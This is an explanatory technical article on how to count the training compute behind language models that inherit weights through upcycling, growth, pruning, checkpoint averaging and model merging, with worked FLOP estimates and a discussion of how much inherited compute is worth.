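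Earlier teams had seen little benefit from disturbing the copied weights. Komatsuzaki et al. found that small amounts of noise had no effect and large amounts hurt performance. He et al. replaced half of each expert's weights with random values in their 2-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement. The length of the runs may explain the difference. He et al. trained on about 110 billion tokens, a tenth of the original pretraining, while Nakamura et al. used half as many tokens as the dense stage. When Nakamura et al. varied the share of replaced weights, smaller shares did well at first but fell behind later.

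In one variant, they replaced all the feed-forward weights of a medium-sized model with random values and kept only the rest, mainly the attention and vocabulary weights. By the published dimensions, these make up less than 6% of the new model's weights. The model still scored 38.9, against 34.5 for fresh training, 37.4 for plain copying and 40.3 for the standard method. The small inherited part accounted for about three quarters of the standard method's gain over fresh training. Lineage compute counts the dense run in full, whereas a rule that assigned inherited compute in proportion to the weights copied would credit this model with almost none of it.

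### When is training from scratch the better buy?

Liew and colleagues tried to turn these conflicting findings into a formula. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them by plain copying, and varied the number of tokens in both stages. For models with eight experts, two of them active, they found:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + B × N₁^(−β) + E

L is the loss, D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the dense and upcycled stages, and N₁ is the size of the dense model. E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The fitted values are A = 16.3, B = 8.53, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.000798, β = 0.112 and E = 0.165. The typical error on models held back from the fit was 0.015.

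More tokens in either stage lower the loss. The unusual term is α₃ log D₁, which makes the two stages interact. As D₁ grows, the exponent on D₂ moves closer to zero, so a longer dense stage gives the upcycled model a better start but slower progress afterwards. The researchers attribute this to a well-trained feed-forward network already being close to the best weights for a dense model, so that its copies diverge less easily. They have no theoretical derivation for the interaction term.

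In the fit above, the interaction is small. Each doubling of D₂ cuts the first term by 4.6% after a dense stage of 1 billion tokens and by 4.4% after one of 74 billion. The corresponding cut for a fresh mixture-of-experts model is 10.6%. Most of the fresh model's faster progress therefore comes from its experts being independent rather than copied, and only a little from the length of the dense stage. However, α₃ was about ten times as large in separate fits for a model with 100 million parameters, so the size of the interaction is uncertain.

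Liew and colleagues also give a threshold beyond which training from scratch is better than upcycling. It is about 4 billion tokens for a dense model with a billion parameters, and it falls as the model grows. The threshold applies only when both stages use the same number of tokens, so it does not by itself rule out most practical uses of upcycling. At the threshold, a model trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens is as good as one trained on 4 billion tokens as a dense model and another 4 billion after upcycling.

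A developer may instead start from a well-trained dense model. The largest in the study was trained on 74 billion tokens, and with that value for D₁ the fitted formulas put the crossover at roughly 40 billion upcycling tokens. Each upcycling token takes 1.75 times as much compute as a dense token, so by the crossover the developer has used nearly as much compute on upcycling as on the dense stage. That lies between the 25% in *OLMoE* and the 120% found by Komatsuzaki and colleagues. The exact point is uncertain, because the two curves differ by only about 0.02 at 20 billion tokens, close to the error of the fit. The formulas also become less reliable at larger scales. For a dense stage of 2 trillion tokens, as in *OLMoE*, they predict that the upcycled model is still slightly ahead after 500 billion more, but the actual fresh model had already caught up by then.

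All of this assumes the dense model has already been trained. Liew and colleagues also considered how to divide a fixed total compute budget when no dense model exists yet. They found that training a dense or mixture-of-experts model directly beat the two-stage route, even with the best possible split between stages. It therefore isn't worth training a dense model just to upcycle it by plain copying. Drop-Upcycling might change that, since its models improved about as fast as ones trained from scratch, but the formula doesn't cover that method.

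### Growing a model in stages

Some developers plan the growth from the beginning. They train a small model, enlarge it and continue training, perhaps several times. The early tokens take less compute because the model has fewer parameters when it processes them.

*FLM-101B* (2023) describes the first attempt to train a language model with more than 100 billion parameters in this way, on a budget of $100,000 and 192 GPUs. The paper explains the saving with a graph of model size over the course of training, where the area under the line represents compute. A model that grows steadily from almost nothing to its final size uses half the compute it would use at full size throughout. If it stays small for most of the run and grows late, the saving is larger. FLM-101B grew late, so its staged sum should be less than half of its final size multiplied by all its tokens.

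In an invented example, a model trains on 200 billion tokens with 10 billion parameters, then 60 billion tokens with 40 billion parameters, then 40 billion tokens with 100 billion parameters. Summing the stages gives 6 × (2.0e21 + 2.4e21 + 4.0e21), or 5.0e22 FLOP, almost half of it from the last 13% of the tokens. Using the final parameter count for all 300 billion tokens gives 6 × 100 billion × 300 billion, or 1.8e23 FLOP, which is 3.6 times as much.

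The larger figure is the compute for a full-size run on the same tokens. That run might have produced a better model than the staged run did, so the figure does not measure the from-scratch equivalent either. *FLM-101B* compares its model with other early models of more than 100 billion parameters, which differed from it in much more than the growth plan. The comparison shows that the staged model was competitive, but not how much staged training reduced its quality.

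Enlarging a network carelessly can undo its training, because new random weights disturb the signals that the old weights were trained on. *52B to 1T* (2024), on the Tele-FLM models, describes masking the new parts so that the enlarged model at first behaves exactly like the smaller one. The mask then fades out over a set number of steps. If the hardware computes the masked parts from the start, N should rise when the model is enlarged, not when the mask is gone.

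### Depth up-scaling

*SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes a simpler method, depth up-scaling, which makes a model deeper by stacking most of it on top of itself. *XMainframe* (2024) describes a programming model built this way. Its developers copied a 30-layer model with 7 billion parameters, removed the last 6 layers from the original and the first 6 from the copy, then joined the two. The result has 48 layers and 10.5 billion parameters. The middle 18 layers of the old model appear twice, and the outer 12 appear once.

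The joined model performs worse than its base at first, because layer 24 now feeds into a copy of layer 7, but it recovers quickly with continued pretraining. If the base had seen 2 trillion tokens and the enlarged model another 100 billion, the staged sum would be 6 × (7e9 × 2e12 + 10.5e9 × 1e11), or 9.0e22 FLOP. The single multiplication would give 1.3e23, nearly 50% more, because it counts the copied layers as if they had also been trained on the original 2 trillion tokens.

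*SOLAR 10.7B* reports better results than Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on standard language tasks, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the added depth, since further training on good data might have improved the smaller model too. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes the missing baseline. It enlarges Llama-3.1-8B from 32 to 48 layers by several methods and also continues training it at its original size. All of these models inherit the same compute, so counting it doesn't change their ranking. The added training compute differs, though, because each token takes over 40% more compute at 11.5 billion parameters than at 8 billion. In an earlier, related comparison by Komatsuzaki and colleagues using T5, repeating layers improved on the original model but did less well than upcycling at a similar running time.

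LLaMA Pro, one of the methods in the 2025 comparison, trains only the 16 added layers and freezes the other 32. This lowers the 6 in the formula to roughly 4.7 FLOP per parameter per token. The forward pass still takes 2, and passing the error signal back through nearly all the layers takes about 2 more. Working out the weight changes would normally take another 2, but here it takes only about 0.7 because just a third of the model is being trained.

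### Pruning

Pruning reverses the error, because most of the training was done on a model larger than the final one. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B is NVIDIA's reduced version of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. If Meta trained the larger model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the commonly cited figure, the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, all of which the smaller model inherits. Using 253 billion parameters with the same token count would give only 2.4e25 FLOP.

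The compute that went into deleted weights counts because those weights took part in every prediction while the remaining weights were learning, and so helped determine what the remaining weights became. The branch points discussed earlier are different because the later training never affected the copied weights.

The method used for Nemotron Ultra, described in *Puzzle* (2024), searches for dispensable parts of a model. It creates several replacements for each layer that need less compute, and scores their effect on quality and speed. An optimisation program then picks one version of each layer so that the whole model meets set limits. For Nemotron Ultra, NVIDIA required a 1.5-fold gain in response speed and a model that fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. NVIDIA then applied a further step to make the model faster and continued the pretraining.

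That last stage adds little compute to the lineage. Even a trillion tokens at 253 billion parameters would take 1.5e24 FLOP, or 4% of the compute the model inherits. Another model from the same work, cut from Llama 3.3 70B to 49 billion parameters, was also trained on long passages, but for only 10 billion tokens, or about 2.9e21 FLOP.

The formula can leave out some of the compute used in such a stage. Developers often train a pruned model to imitate its parent's outputs, a method known as distillation, so the parent must also process every token. With a 405-billion-parameter parent and a 253-billion-parameter child, the parent's forward pass would raise the compute per token by about half. The search for replacements also takes compute, although that compute goes toward choosing an architecture as much as training one.

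NVIDIA has since applied the method to models that already have experts. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron-3-Super in which the search cut expert layers by different amounts, depending on how much each seemed to matter for accuracy. Removing whole experts reduces the total parameter count but not the active count if each token still goes to the same number of experts of the same size. The model then needs less storage, but each further token of training takes as much compute as before.

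## How is compute counted when a model has several parents?

Nearly all the models discussed so far descend from a single chain of training runs, so their lineage compute is the sum along that chain. Merging several trained models produces a model with several parents, and those parents usually share ancestors. Adding up the parents' totals then counts the shared training once for each parent.

### The family-tree procedure

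Start from the final weights and trace them back. Draw a line to every model whose weights went into them, do the same for each of those models, and continue until every line ends at random weights. Then list the training runs on the tree, strike out duplicates and add up the rest:

lineage compute = Σ C(r) for every distinct run r in R + C(merge) + C(later training)

R is the set of runs that produced the parents' weights, and C is the compute of each step. Because R is a set, a base model shared by ten parents contributes only one term.

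Suppose a company trains a base model with 3.0e24 FLOP, trains four specialists from it with a further 1e23 FLOP each, and averages the specialists' weights. The five training runs total 3.4e24 FLOP. Each specialist has a lineage compute of 3.1e24 FLOP, so adding the four lineages would give 12.4e24 FLOP, more than 3.5 times the correct total, because it would count the base run four times.

The merge itself adds very little compute. Averaging four models takes four multiplications and three additions per parameter, or 7e11 FLOP for models with 100 billion parameters. A dense model of that size uses about as much compute to process four tokens.

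If the specialists start from different checkpoints of the base run, the run is split at those checkpoints and each segment counts once. If three specialists start from the finished base and one starts from the halfway point, the total is still 3.4e24. If all four start from the halfway point, only the first half of the base run counts, and the total falls to 1.9e24.

Merging a model with one of its ancestors leaves the lineage compute unchanged, because the ancestor's compute is already counted. For example, Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses, describes averaging a specialist with the model it came from to recover skills the specialist had lost.

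### Averaging checkpoints of one run

Developers also average several checkpoints from a single training run. The latest checkpoint's lineage compute includes all the compute used to train the earlier ones, so the average has the same lineage compute as the latest checkpoint.

Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested averaging checkpoints from a single training run, usually ten at a time, on models with up to 200 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters, the best spacing between checkpoints was about 8 billion tokens. After 1.65 trillion tokens, that model's lineage compute is 1.3e22 FLOP. Adding up the ten checkpoints' totals would give almost ten times as much, because it would count their shared training repeatedly.

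While the learning rate was still constant, averaging raised this model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6. A model with 10 billion active parameters rose from 54.3 to 61.6. To compare averaging with the usual decay of the learning rate, the team trained two branches from a checkpoint at 1.4 trillion tokens, one at a constant rate and one with decay, each for 250 billion tokens. The averaged constant-rate model was ahead early on and roughly level with the decayed one later.

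Both branches have the same lineage compute at the same token count. Averaging saves compute on runs that would never have entered the lineage. To estimate how a half-trained model would perform after decay, a developer can average recent checkpoints instead of running a separate decay branch, each of which took Liu and colleagues about 1.1e22 FLOP.

The ByteDance paper explains the gain by treating the loss near a good solution as a bowl:

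L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

θ* is the bottom of the bowl, δ is a checkpoint's displacement from it, and H describes the curvature. Averaging the weights also averages the displacements, which partly cancel if the checkpoints lie on different sides. In one dimension, checkpoints at −1 and +2 average to +0.5, which is closer to the bottom than either. Checkpoints at +1 and +2 average to +1.5, which is better than the two losses' average but worse than the better checkpoint. In a perfect bowl, averaging therefore always beats the typical checkpoint, but it beats the best one only when the errors cancel enough. It helps little after the learning rate has become very low, because the checkpoints then sit close together.

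More elaborate weightings than a plain average seem to matter little late in training. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses the plain average of recent checkpoints as its standard baseline because that average gave the lowest and most stable loss. *WSM* (2025) derives weights that make the average approximate a given decay schedule. Meta and DeepSeek report merging during the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, without giving details. If DeepSeek averaged checkpoints of the main run, the earlier estimate of 3.3e24 FLOP for V3 needs no correction.

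Averaging can also help recover a failed run. In a small experiment, the ByteDance team used a very high learning rate to make training collapse, averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse, and successfully resumed training from the result. As at any branch point, the failed run's steps after the last of those checkpoints are not part of the resumed model's lineage.

### Merging fine-tuned models

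*Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often gives better accuracy than the best single version. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Its lineage includes the base run and the fine-tuning run for every version in the average, but not the runs for versions that the developer tried and left out.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merges up to 12 public fine-tuned models for each of four bases, including Qwen3-8B. Adding the total training compute of 12 Qwen3-8B descendants would give more than 2e25 FLOP, because it would count the base 12 times. The correct total is the base's 1.7e24 FLOP plus the compute of the 12 fine-tuning runs.

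Each additional parent adds the compute of its whole training run to the total, but the added benefit shrinks. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most of the improvement comes from the first few specialists and that gains fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number merged. Going from the four specialists in the example to eight would add another 4e23 FLOP to the lineage but would probably improve the model less than the first four did.

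Reported gains also depend on which parent is used as the baseline. The ByteDance paper cites a merge of WizardLM, a general model, with WizardMath that raised the score on school mathematics from WizardLM's 2.2 to 66.3. WizardMath's own score would be the fairer baseline.

Command A has a more complicated tree. Cohere first trained the base model to follow instructions, then trained six specialists from it, for code, safety, document search, mathematics, languages and long texts. It merged them, trained six new specialists from the merged model with reinforcement learning and preference data, merged those, and finished with a "polishing" stage. If we count each specialist's training as one run and the polishing as another, the tree has 15 runs. Adding up the parents' totals at both merges would count the pretraining 6 × 6 = 36 times.

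Cohere merged models with plain weighted averages because it found no significant benefit from more complex methods. An average of averages is itself a weighted average, so the order of merging doesn't affect the count if no training happens between merges. Choosing the averaging weights was harder, since Cohere tracked about 500 measures of performance and testing each candidate took far more compute than creating it. These tests don't change any model's weights, so they are left out of the lineage, as data experiments are.

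The merged models scored on average 1.8% lower than the specialists in the specialists' own fields, and most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist. Merging therefore gave Cohere one model with nearly all the specialists' skills. A short round of gentle fine-tuning brought many measures back to the specialists' level or above. Polishing then raised the model's win rate against GPT-4o on code, as judged by people, from 30.0% to 46.8%. Because of these later steps, the finished model's performance is poor evidence about merging alone.

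### Merging separately trained experts

Other methods keep the specialists' skills in separate parts of the final model. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) trained language models on different subjects and combined them, which gave better predictions than standard models trained with the same compute. A new specialist could start from a mixture of existing ones, in which case its total includes the runs behind all of them. Combining the models' output probabilities leaves their weights separate, so the total for the collection includes every run behind any of its models, counting shared runs once.

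*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) turns such a collection into one mixture-of-experts model. The developer trains copies of one model on different data, uses their feed-forward networks as the experts, averages the remaining weights and then trains the combined model further. Each expert comes from its own training run, unlike in upcycling from a single parent, and the final joint training adds another run.

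*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a version for organisations that cannot share their data. The team first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then adds a second copy of the model's feed-forward networks and trains only that copy and its routing weights, on 50 billion tokens of private data. The public model's feed-forward networks and attention stay frozen so that copies trained in different places remain compatible. In the test, the team stood in for the data owners, using seven specialised datasets.

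The final model has 37 billion parameters in total and uses 20 billion when four of its eight experts are active. This implies about 4.25 billion parameters per expert and 3 billion in the shared parts. During an owner's training, each token passes through two experts and the shared parts, which together have 11.5 billion parameters. The method used for LLaMA Pro's partly frozen model counts about 4 FLOP for each of these parameters and another 2 for each one in the new expert, which gives about 5.5e10 FLOP per token.

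The paper gives 400 billion tokens in total for the experts, or about 2.2e22 FLOP at that rate. Adding 4.2e22 FLOP for the public model brings the lineage compute to about 6.4e22 FLOP. Counting the public run once for each of the eight experts would give 3.6e23 FLOP.

The next table shows average scores from a smaller experiment with public text and three specialised datasets.

| Model | Average score |
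|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Plain average of weights | 39.6 |
| Weighted average | 42.2 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, adapted | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute | 51.5 |

The plain average scored below the best single parent, even though its lineage includes that parent's training and more. The merged models had similar amounts of training in their lineages, but their scores ranged from 39.6 to 47.8, so lineage compute can't be used to tell a good merge from a bad one. The adapted Branch-Train-MiX is a weak version of the method because its final training couldn't use the private data.

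With all eight experts, FlexOlmo scored 52.4, ten points (24%) above its best single parent, the public model. The paper's headline figure of 41% does not follow from the averages in its main tables. In another test, the researchers added mathematics and code experts to a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The expanded model scored 52.8, against 49.8 for a standard model trained on the same number of additional tokens, but it took 2.5 times as much compute to run.

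FlexOlmo also lets users remove an expert and the influence of its owner's data. Removing one lowers the lineage's compute count by about 2.7e21 FLOP, because the other experts never trained alongside it. Deleting an expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would not lower the count, just as pruning does not. A small part of a FlexOlmo expert's influence would remain after removal if the optional final step, which tunes the routing weights of all the experts together, had been run.

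### Cheap merges, small shares and borrowed parts

In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) at TNG Technology Consulting made a very large model with almost no compute. They combined two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model R1 and the general model V3-0324. The result, R1T Chimera, takes its routed experts, which each process only some tokens, from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. On the average of two tests, it came close to R1, the stronger parent, while writing about 40% fewer tokens.

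Copying weights takes no floating-point operations, so TNG's added compute was practically zero. Both parents descend from DeepSeek-V3, so the Chimera's lineage compute is DeepSeek-V3's 3.3e24 FLOP plus each parent's later training. Adding the parents' totals would count DeepSeek-V3's compute twice, giving at least 6.6e24 FLOP.

Counting the shared base once follows from the definition of lineage compute. There is no agreement on whether the inherited training belongs in an official figure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded branches, but exclude existing resources that anyone can download for free. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes open resources. Under either approach, TNG's figure would be close to zero, since both parents were public. Casper and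 colleagues argue that the records behind open models are often inconsistent and that such models already give everyone the same starting point. They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, so that a company can't hide its pretraining by publishing the base model first. Their principles measure a developer's project, which makes them a poor guide to how much training a model contains. (EU guidance has its own rule on merged weights, which belongs with the legal thresholds.)

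A parent with a tiny weight in the average is harder to count sensibly. Lineage compute includes its whole run at a weight of 0.1% and none of it at zero, so a developer could inflate a model's total by averaging in a large model at a tiny weight. Multiplying each parent's total by its weight instead would undercount the training. In the example with four specialists, it gives 3.1e24 FLOP, the same total as if three of the specialist runs had never happened.

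A parent's influence also does not grow in proportion to its weight. Klagges and colleagues varied R1's share from zero to one and found that reasoning ability improved gradually, but the habit of marking the end of a reasoning passage appeared abruptly at a share of about 50.4%. There is no agreed rule for counting parents with small shares. The best option seems to be to count the parent's run in full and publish each parent's weight. Repeating the merge without one parent, as Cohere does with its specialist models, shows whether that parent matters. The choice usually has little effect on the total, because a parent that shares its base with the others adds only its own later training. In the example, that is 1e23 FLOP, or 3% of the total.

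Developers often attach a trained vision encoder to a language model and keep the encoder frozen. Lineage compute includes the encoder's training run once, because the encoder's weights are part of the final model. Freezing the encoder reduces only the compute of later training. If no error signal has to pass back through the encoder, each further token takes 2 FLOP per encoder parameter instead of 6.

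The amounts are often small. Training K2.5's vision encoder, for instance, took only about half a percent as much compute as the model's main stage. But a frozen part can also make up most of the total, as the public model does in FlexOlmo. There is no settled rule for where one model ends and another begins. A separate program that describes pictures in words for a language model would normally count as a second model in the same system. In distillation, the teacher model passes on no weights, so it is not a parent on the family tree. Casper and colleagues would still count its compute, and it would also count under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

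If a parent's compute is unknown, the known runs give a minimum for the total. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission's draft both accept reasonable estimates, and Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify theirs in an itemised report. But estimates of each parent's compute aren't enough to calculate the total without knowing which training runs the parents share. Suppose two parents' makers each report a lineage compute of 3.1e24 FLOP, of which 1e23 is specialist training. If both parents started from the same base, the merged model's total is 3.2e24 FLOP, because the base is counted once. If each had its own base, the total is 6.2e24 FLOP.

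## Does inherited compute buy as much as new compute?

Lineage compute counts old and new FLOP equally, but they may not improve the finished model equally. In experiments, the effect of inherited compute has ranged from helping as much as new compute to making the model worse than it would have been without it.

A simple ratio puts the results on one scale:

value of an inherited FLOP = (from-scratch equivalent − added compute) ÷ inherited compute

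A value of 1 means that inherited compute improved performance as much as new compute, so lineage compute equals the from-scratch equivalent. A value of 0 means that the developer could have reached the same performance from random weights with the added compute alone. A negative value means that starting from the inherited weights was worse than starting from random ones.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

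OpenAI made such a comparison in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes a network of about 159 million parameters that learned mainly by playing against itself. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019, when the system beat the world champions 2–0.

During those ten months, the team kept changing the network, the training settings and the parts of the game that the system could handle. The game's publisher also released new versions. After each change, the team transferred the old weights into the new setup instead of starting over. It did this more than twenty times and called the process surgery. Where possible, the altered network at first chose the same moves as the old one.

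It then trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights, using the final setup throughout. The paper gives compute in petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64e19 FLOP, the work of a machine that performs 1e15 operations per second for a day.

| System | PetaFLOP/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 770 ± 50 | 6.7e22 |
| Rerun | 150 ± 5 | 1.3e22 |

Rerun, which was trained from scratch with the final setup, used about 1.3e22 FLOP and won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Training a model from scratch with that setup to match OpenAI Five would therefore take less than 1.3e22 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the compute used to train OpenAI Five.

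Much of the 6.7e22 FLOP went into training on old versions of the game, with settings that the team later improved. A fresh run with those settings would have wasted compute too, so this comparison doesn't show that weights lose four fifths of their value when a developer carries them over. The old weights do seem to have done some lasting harm, since OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was still improving when the team stopped it. But there was only one run of each kind. The ten months also included restarts and reverts, and if the 6.7e22 FLOP includes training that the team threw away, the true lineage compute is lower.

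Rerun also depended on OpenAI Five because the team found the final setup by training that earlier model. Berner and colleagues say that starting with a run like Rerun would have been impossible. Because Rerun inherited no weights, its lineage compute includes only its own 1.3e22 FLOP, but the project needed both runs, which together used about 8.0e22 FLOP.

During the project, reusing checkpoints clearly saved compute and time. Training from scratch after each of twenty changes, with as much compute as Rerun each time, would have taken 2.6e23 FLOP, four times what OpenAI Five used, and 40 months, though the team would probably have made fewer changes. The last switch to a new version of the game came eight days before the championship match, which was too late to train from scratch, since Rerun took two months.

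### How much new data is pretraining worth?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied inheritance without a changing setup. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. They then asked how much more Python a fresh model of the same size would have needed to match the pretrained one. They call this amount the effective data transferred:

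D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the experiments. For English to Python, k is 1.9e4, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 770, so D_T is about 1.4e8 characters. Thanks to its pretraining, the model performs as if it had seen 140 million more characters of Python, some 470 times what it was actually given. (The paper's own reading of this example, from a graph, is about 1,000 times, so the formula is off by a factor of two here.)

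The pretraining text had 24 billion characters of English, so the equivalent 140 million characters of Python are only 0.6% of that amount. Compute is roughly proportional to data when two models are the same size and go over their data equally often, so a FLOP spent on English was worth about 0.006 of a FLOP spent on Python. The figure is so low partly because it includes only what the English run contributed to Python.

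Pretraining helps more when the old data is closer to the new task. With pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, the formula gives 5.5e8 characters for the same example, almost four times as much. Pretraining also helps larger models more, and ten times the parameters gives 2.4 times the transfer. It helps most when data for the new task is scarce. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, so the multiplier drops from about 470 to about 70.

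Inherited compute can make a model worse when there is plenty of new data. Models with a million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better from random weights than after pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to have hardened and no longer adapt well. Some small pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 100 times the data that a model of their size could make good use of. However, the researchers had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, and they caution that large models might behave differently.

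"Scaling Laws for Transfer" also compares the compute needed to train models on Python from scratch and from a pretrained checkpoint, leaving out the compute used for pretraining. With 300 million characters of Python, the pretrained models did better for the same added compute. With 10 billion, the best results for a given amount of added compute were about the same for both, so the inherited compute saved almost nothing.

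### Warm starts

Two years earlier, Ash and Adams (2019) had found a similar problem in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, where the old and new data came from the same source. They trained an image classifier on half of a collection of small photographs, then continued training it on the whole collection. They trained a second classifier on the whole collection from random weights. Both learned the training images equally well, but the first was less accurate on new images, at 74.4% against 78.0% with one common optimizer and 51.7% against 56.2% with another.

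Ash and Adams then searched for learning rates and batch sizes that would close the gap. Some did, but with those settings the continued classifier took about as long to train as a fresh one, even without counting the first round. Its final weights also bore little relation to its starting weights. The new training had in effect erased the first round, so the value of an inherited FLOP was about zero.

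Ash and Adams got better results by multiplying all the weights by a number between 0 and 1 and adding a little random noise before the second round. This closed the gap in accuracy, and the classifier still trained faster than one with random weights. Shrinking the weights further tended to improve accuracy but lengthened training. The same first round could be worth nothing or a good deal, depending on how the developer used its weights.

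These results don't apply directly to language models, because the classifiers were trained on the same labelled images many times, while a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. Ash and Adams see no conflict between their results and the many studies in which pretraining helps. When Ibrahim and colleagues updated a language model with some replay of old data, it nearly matched a model retrained on all the data, so each unit of its inherited compute was worth close to one unit of new compute.

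### Can a base model have too much training?

Developers now train many models on far more text than the usual rule for the best use of compute, which suggests about 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. The extra training generally makes the base model better, but it may also make it a worse starting point for further training.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took public checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on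 ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version was about as good as the one trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

By the rule of thumb, training on the last 0.7 trillion tokens took 4.2e21 FLOP, and it made the fine-tuned model worse. The model inherited 1.8e22 FLOP but performed like one that had inherited 9e21 FLOP.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. The longer a model has trained, the more a given change to its weights damages what it knows, and eventually this damage outweighs the benefit of the extra training. They saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models may just not have trained for long enough, since they had seen about 430 tokens per parameter and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500.

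The researchers point out a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining still led to more damage from fine-tuning.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, nevertheless attribute the problem mostly to the learning rate. They explain this by sharpness, or how strongly a model's predictions change when its weights change slightly. A high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions because large steps overshoot there. As the rate falls, the model can settle into a sharper region, and later fine-tuning then does more damage. SmolLM3-3B was trained at a constant learning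 rate for most of its run, and forgetting jumped just when the rate began to fall.

Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and say they can't strictly claim causation. Their account also makes the small-model results of Springer and colleagues hard to explain, since every one of those runs ended at the same learning rate. But the longer runs spent more steps at low learning rates, so both explanations may be partly right.

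A developer who expects a model to be trained further can leave out the final learning rate decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining loss was 0.127 higher than that of the best model with decay, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best of the models with decay. For the smaller model, the gain was only 0.3 points. So when two base models have the same training compute, the one with the higher pretraining loss can still perform better after fine-tuning.

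The fine-tuning method matters too. Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates in fine-tuning preserved more of the base model's abilities, even when the model had learned the new data equally well. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that replacing the abrupt switch from pretraining to fine-tuning with a gradual one did less damage to OLMo-1B. On one of two instruction sets, the method's best result came from the final checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained. Replaying old data also helped. The last part of OLMo-1B's pretraining was apparently useful, though ordinary fine-tuning made it look wasted.

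### How to estimate a from-scratch equivalent

To estimate how much compute a model trained from scratch would need to match the descendant, a developer first trains a series of models from random weights, each with a different amount of compute. Their losses usually lie close to a smooth curve, and the developer finds the point on it where the loss equals the descendant's.

Suppose the curve for fresh models is

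L = 1.60 + 0.30 × (C / 1e24)^(−0.15)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Solving for C gives

C = 1e24 × (0.30 / (L − 1.60))^(1/0.15)

A hypothetical model that inherits 1.0e24 FLOP and adds 2.5e23 FLOP has a lineage compute of 1.25e24 FLOP. Its from-scratch equivalent depends on the loss the developer measures.

| Measured loss | From-scratch equivalent (FLOP) | Value of an inherited FLOP |
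|---|---|---|
| 1.880 | 1.58e24 | 1.33 |
| 1.890 | 1.25e24 | 1.00 |
| 1.900 | 1.00e24 | 0.75 |
| 1.970 | 2.5e23 | 0 |

A difference of 0.01 in the loss changes the estimate by about a quarter, because large models improve slowly with more compute. The upcycling formula of Liew and colleagues had a typical error of 0.015. With an error of that size, the 1.25e24 in the table could be anything from 0.9e24 to 1.8e24.

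Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, stacked copies of a half-billion-parameter model's layers to make billion-parameter models, trained these further, and compared them with fresh models of the same size. The enlarged models were ahead after a small number of new tokens, but the fresh models eventually overtook them as training continued. Since the comparison leaves out the parent's training, the value of an inherited FLOP is zero at the crossover and negative after it.

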